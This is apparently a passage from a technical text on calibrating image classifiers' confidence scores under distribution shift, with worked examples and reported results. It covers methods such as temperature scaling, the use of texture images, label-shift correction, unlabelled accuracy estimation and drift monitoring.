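Correcting for label shift means weighting the calibration images by class, and the weights can be estimated from how often the classifier predicts each label in deployment. Suppose a classifier outputs "person" for 90 percent of images with a person and 10 percent of the others. If it outputs "person" for 14 percent of deployment images, the true share π of images with a person solves 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.14, so π is 5 percent. If half the calibration images show a person, those images get a weight of 0.1 and the rest get 1.9. This assumes that images of each class look the same in deployment as in the calibration set.

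### Expectation Consistency Loss

Calibration doesn't require matching the whole distribution of images. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, the accuracy at a score stays the same if and only if the average chance of success among images with that score stays the same. This restates the zero-covariance condition from the previous section.

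Their method trains the network to meet this condition. An extra output layer estimates the chance q that the predicted label is right, using the network's internal features. Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b^{\text{dep}}}{N^{\text{dep}}}\,\bigl|\bar q_{\text{cal}}(b)-\bar q_{\text{dep}}(b)\bigr|$$

The index b runs over score bins, the fraction is the share of deployment images that fall in bin b, and the bars denote separate averages over the labelled and unlabelled images in that bin. If deployment images scored 0.9 have a lower average q than labelled images scored 0.9, the penalty pushes the network to give the two groups different scores. Small training batches give biased gradients for this penalty, so the method keeps running averages for each bin.

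Dong and colleagues tested it on handwritten and photographed digits, on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes) and on ImageNet with sketches as the target. The table gives some of their results as ECE in percent. TransCal uses importance weighting, and PseudoCal calibrates on synthetic images made by blending.

| Target images | Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation Consistency Loss |
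|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 |
| PACS photographs | ResNet50 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| PACS cartoons | Wide-ResNet50 | 25.4 | 25.2 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet sketches | ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points in either direction. The remaining errors are large, especially on house numbers, where scores are off by more than 20 points on average.

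The weak point is the estimate q, which the network learns from labelled images and then applies to unfamiliar ones. If q stays too high in fog, the two averages can match even though the accuracy differs, and the penalty then makes no correction.

Dong and colleagues also list errors of 0.3 to 3.8 percent for an "oracle" that uses labels from the target images. These figures may be mislabelled, because they are identical to the errors on the source images, including the standard deviations, for the three networks where the paper gives both. If so, they don't show how much labels from the target images reduce the error.

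### Perturbed images and distance-based temperatures

A team without any deployment images can try to imitate them. A 2021 method by Tomani and colleagues randomly alters the calibration images before fitting the map. Roschewitz and colleagues note that the result can only be as good as the match between these alterations and the real shift.

The map also averages over altered and unaltered images. Suppose labels scored 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time on clean images and 60 percent of the time on blurred ones. A map fitted to equal numbers of both at that score changes 0.9 to 0.75, which is 0.15 too low for clean images and 0.15 too high for blurred ones.

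Density-aware calibration, a later method by Tomani and colleagues, gives each image its own temperature instead of using one compromise temperature for all images. The temperature depends on the image's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training data, measured at several layers of the network, so unfamiliar images can get lower confidence scores. Like a competency score, the method relies on familiarity being related to accuracy.

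Energy-based calibration (Kim and Kwon, 2024) also sets a temperature for each image but bases it on the energy of the logits, −ln Σ exp(z_k). It fits one normal distribution to the energies of correctly labelled images and another to those of wrongly labelled and OOD images. It then sets a new image's temperature according to how typical the image's energy is of each group.

### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

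Energy-based calibration needs some OOD images, and Kim and Kwon took theirs from Textures, a collection of photographs of surfaces and patterns. Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether simpler maps would benefit from the same images. They added texture photographs to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, and gave each a target probability of 1/K for all K classes. A high score on a texture photograph then increases the loss, which favours a higher temperature.

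Suppose a two-class classifier gives every ordinary image a score of 0.90 and is right on 90 percent of them, so the best temperature is 1. It also gives every texture photograph a score of 0.95. Adding one texture photograph to the calibration set for every ten ordinary images raises the best temperature to about 1.3 and lowers the score on ordinary images to 0.84. This score is too low for ordinary images, but it is better than 0.90 whenever accuracy is below 87 percent.

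### The comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues

Many studies of calibration under shift use artificial corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues trained their 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in real data:

| Data set | Images | What changes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Photographs of living things | Subtypes within each class | 17 |
| Entity30 | Photographs | Subtypes within each class | 30 |
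| iWildCam | Wildlife camera images | Location and class frequencies | 182 |
| DomainNet | Photographs | Image type, such as sketches or paintings, and class frequencies | 345 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | Scanner | 4 |
| CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | Scanner, patients and disease frequency | 2 |
| Retinal collections | Photographs of the retina | Equipment, patients and disease frequency | 5 |
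| CameLyon | Tissue samples | Staining | 2 |

Researchers trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned up to five foundation models per task. They combined five training losses with temperature scaling, two forms of isotonic regression and energy-based calibration, each with and without texture photographs.

For networks trained from scratch, maps fitted with texture photographs had the best calibration under shift on all eight data sets, by both ECE and Brier score. The photographs helped even on medical images, which look nothing like them. Among the maps fitted with these photographs, the choice of map made no statistically significant difference. Temperature scaling with the photographs was at least as good as energy-based calibration, a specialised method, so most of that method's benefit seems to come from its extra data.

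Density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms and did little on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays. On tissue samples, it worsened calibration under shift for some maps.

On five of the eight data sets, the maps that did best under shift tended to have a higher ECE on images from the original distribution. This is because a higher temperature lowers every score, including those for ordinary images, as in the two-class example. A team whose vehicle rarely encounters unusual conditions might reasonably leave out the texture photographs.

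Changing the training loss helped mainly when no calibration map was applied, since no loss was consistently better than the standard one after a map. Without a map, the best loss combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading probability over the classes. Among networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight data sets, and on Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of standard training.

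The advantage of texture photographs also held for fine-tuned foundation models. A separate test indicated that these models were better calibrated because of their pretraining, not their size.

Averaging three randomly chosen models into an ensemble improved calibration under shift whichever calibration map was used. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift than applying it to the average, but a higher ECE on ordinary images for five data sets. Texture photographs often made an ensemble's calibration worse, both under shift and on ordinary images.

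A likely reason is that averaging already lowers the scores when the members disagree. If two of three members give "person" 0.9 and the third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.63. Disagreement is probably more common on unfamiliar images, so averaging calibrated members produces lower scores where accuracy is lower. Fitting a temperature to the average on ordinary images reverses some of this reduction, while fitting it on texture photographs lowers the scores more than necessary.

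Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fine-tuning foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each, and then averaging. For a single model, they recommend temperature scaling with texture photographs. None of their tasks involved driving or object detection, so a vehicle team would have to test this advice on its own data.

### Training methods from 2026

Two recent methods change the network's training without using deployment images. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that shifts mostly alter fine texture, which networks rely on too heavily. The method removes fine detail from some training images, much as strong JPEG compression does, so that the network learns to use shapes.

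The filtering leaves the network underconfident on ordinary images. The method therefore computes two gradients at each step, one for the main loss and one for the calibration error on unfiltered images. If following the main gradient would increase the calibration error, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g=g_{\text{main}}-\frac{g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{calib}}}{\lVert g_{\text{calib}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{calib}}$$

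Filtering and the gradient correction both seem necessary. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, filtering alone gave an ECE of 11.5 percent on ordinary images and 9.8 percent on corrupted ones. The gradient correction alone gave 2.2 and 18.6 percent, and together they gave 0.7 and 6.8 percent.

For a DenseNet-121 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the full method lowered ECE from 23.5 percent with standard training to 9.0 percent. Adding a calibration map to both networks can remove much of such a gain. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, ECE on an unseen style fell from 36.5 to 20.4 percent without a map, but only from 15.1 to 13.9 percent after temperature scaling. Results also vary between experiments. Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 2.4 percent on tissue samples in their main comparison and 1.1 percent in a later one.

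Networks are often best calibrated early in training, so Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, save the version with the lowest validation ECE, such as the one after 60 of 200 passes through CIFAR-10. They then train the network again with a penalty for departing from that version's class probabilities. A second penalty uses the early version's internal features to compare each image with the average of every class, and discourages high scores for images that lie between classes.

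On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 3.4 to 0.5 percent with almost no change in accuracy. Using a late version as the reference gave 2.1 percent, which suggests that the early version contributes useful information. On corrupted images, the method had a lower ECE than most of the methods it was compared with at every level of severity. However, its advantage over an ordinary map is uncertain because the main comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which had already brought a different ResNet to 0.8 percent on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Guo and colleagues.

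### Estimating accuracy without labels

If scores are calibrated on deployment images, their average equals the accuracy on those images, so a team could estimate accuracy without labels by averaging the scores. The estimate is only as accurate as the calibration, which may not hold under distribution shift. For the satellite encoders under heavy cloud in the previous section, average confidence would have overstated accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points.

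*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposes a variant that sets a threshold so that the share of labelled images scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. The share of deployment images scoring above the same threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy on them.

They also showed that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Two situations can have the same labelled calibration data and the same unlabelled deployment images but different deployment labels. Any method gives the same estimate in both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

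In the following example, two reasonable assumptions can lead to different answers. Half the calibration images show a person. A classifier outputs "person" whenever it detects an upright shape, which it does in 90 percent of images with a person and 30 percent of the others. Its "person" labels are therefore right 75 percent of the time and its "no person" labels 87.5 percent of the time, and it uses these values as its scores. In deployment, it detects an upright shape in 33 percent of images.

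- Under covariate shift, each label is right as often as before, so the accuracy is 0.33 × 0.75 + 0.67 × 0.875, or 83 percent. This is also the average score.
- Under label shift, the share of images with a person must have fallen to 5 percent to produce the 33 percent. The accuracy is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.7, or 71 percent.

The unlabelled images fit both explanations equally well. Someone has to know which kind of shift occurred, or label some images to find out.

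### Monitoring scores in use

Changes in the scores can still show when labelling is worthwhile. A growing share of low scores usually means the images have become harder. A change in how often each label occurs may indicate label shift. If all scores move on the day of a software update, faulty preprocessing is a likely cause. Distances and reconstruction losses can reveal unfamiliar images even when the softmax scores remain high.

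Such changes are not always harmful, and large samples make even trivial ones statistically significant. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.002 between the averages of two sets of 100,000 independent images is more than four standard errors. Video frames are not independent, which produces even more false alarms, so it is better to compare averages for whole journeys.

Other failures leave the scores unchanged, so monitoring the scores does not detect them. In the day and night example, more night driving lowers the accuracy at a score of 0.9. A record of the time of day would reveal the increase in night driving. Scores also stay the same when the annotation rules change, or when a new kind of object receives the same high scores as familiar ones. In object detection, a missed pedestrian has no score to monitor.

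Monitoring therefore needs regular labelled samples as well. Suppose a team labels 200 randomly chosen images with scores near 0.9 every month and investigates if the model is right on 172 or fewer. If accuracy is still 90 percent, the check raises a false alarm in about one month in 23. If accuracy has fallen to 83 percent, the check detects the drop almost nine times in ten.

### One map for several conditions

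A team that has labelled images from several conditions must decide whether to fit one calibration map to all of them. In the day and night example, fitting a single map by minimising the average Brier score over an equal mix leaves the confidence score at 0.90, which is wrong by 0.09 in both conditions.

Minimising the Brier score in the worse condition gives a confidence score of 0.81. Night images are harder to predict, so they determine the result, and the score is correct at night but 0.18 too low by day. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, show that this is a general problem. The predictor with the smallest worst-case loss is optimal for the hardest distribution, where even the best possible predictions have the highest loss. Its calibration error can differ between distributions, and they prove that a trade-off between calibration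 and refinement remains even for this predictor.

A single recalibration map is enough only if the accuracy at each score is the same in every condition. Otherwise the map needs the condition as an input, and a vehicle can often get this from its clock, its rain sensor or the image. Separate maps for day and night can then correct the same score differently in each condition, as multicalibration does.

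Fitting a separate map for each condition leaves fewer labelled images per map, so each map is noisier. With few images per condition, a team can fit one slope to all the data and a separate offset for each condition. This adds only one parameter per additional condition, but it assumes that a condition shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every score.
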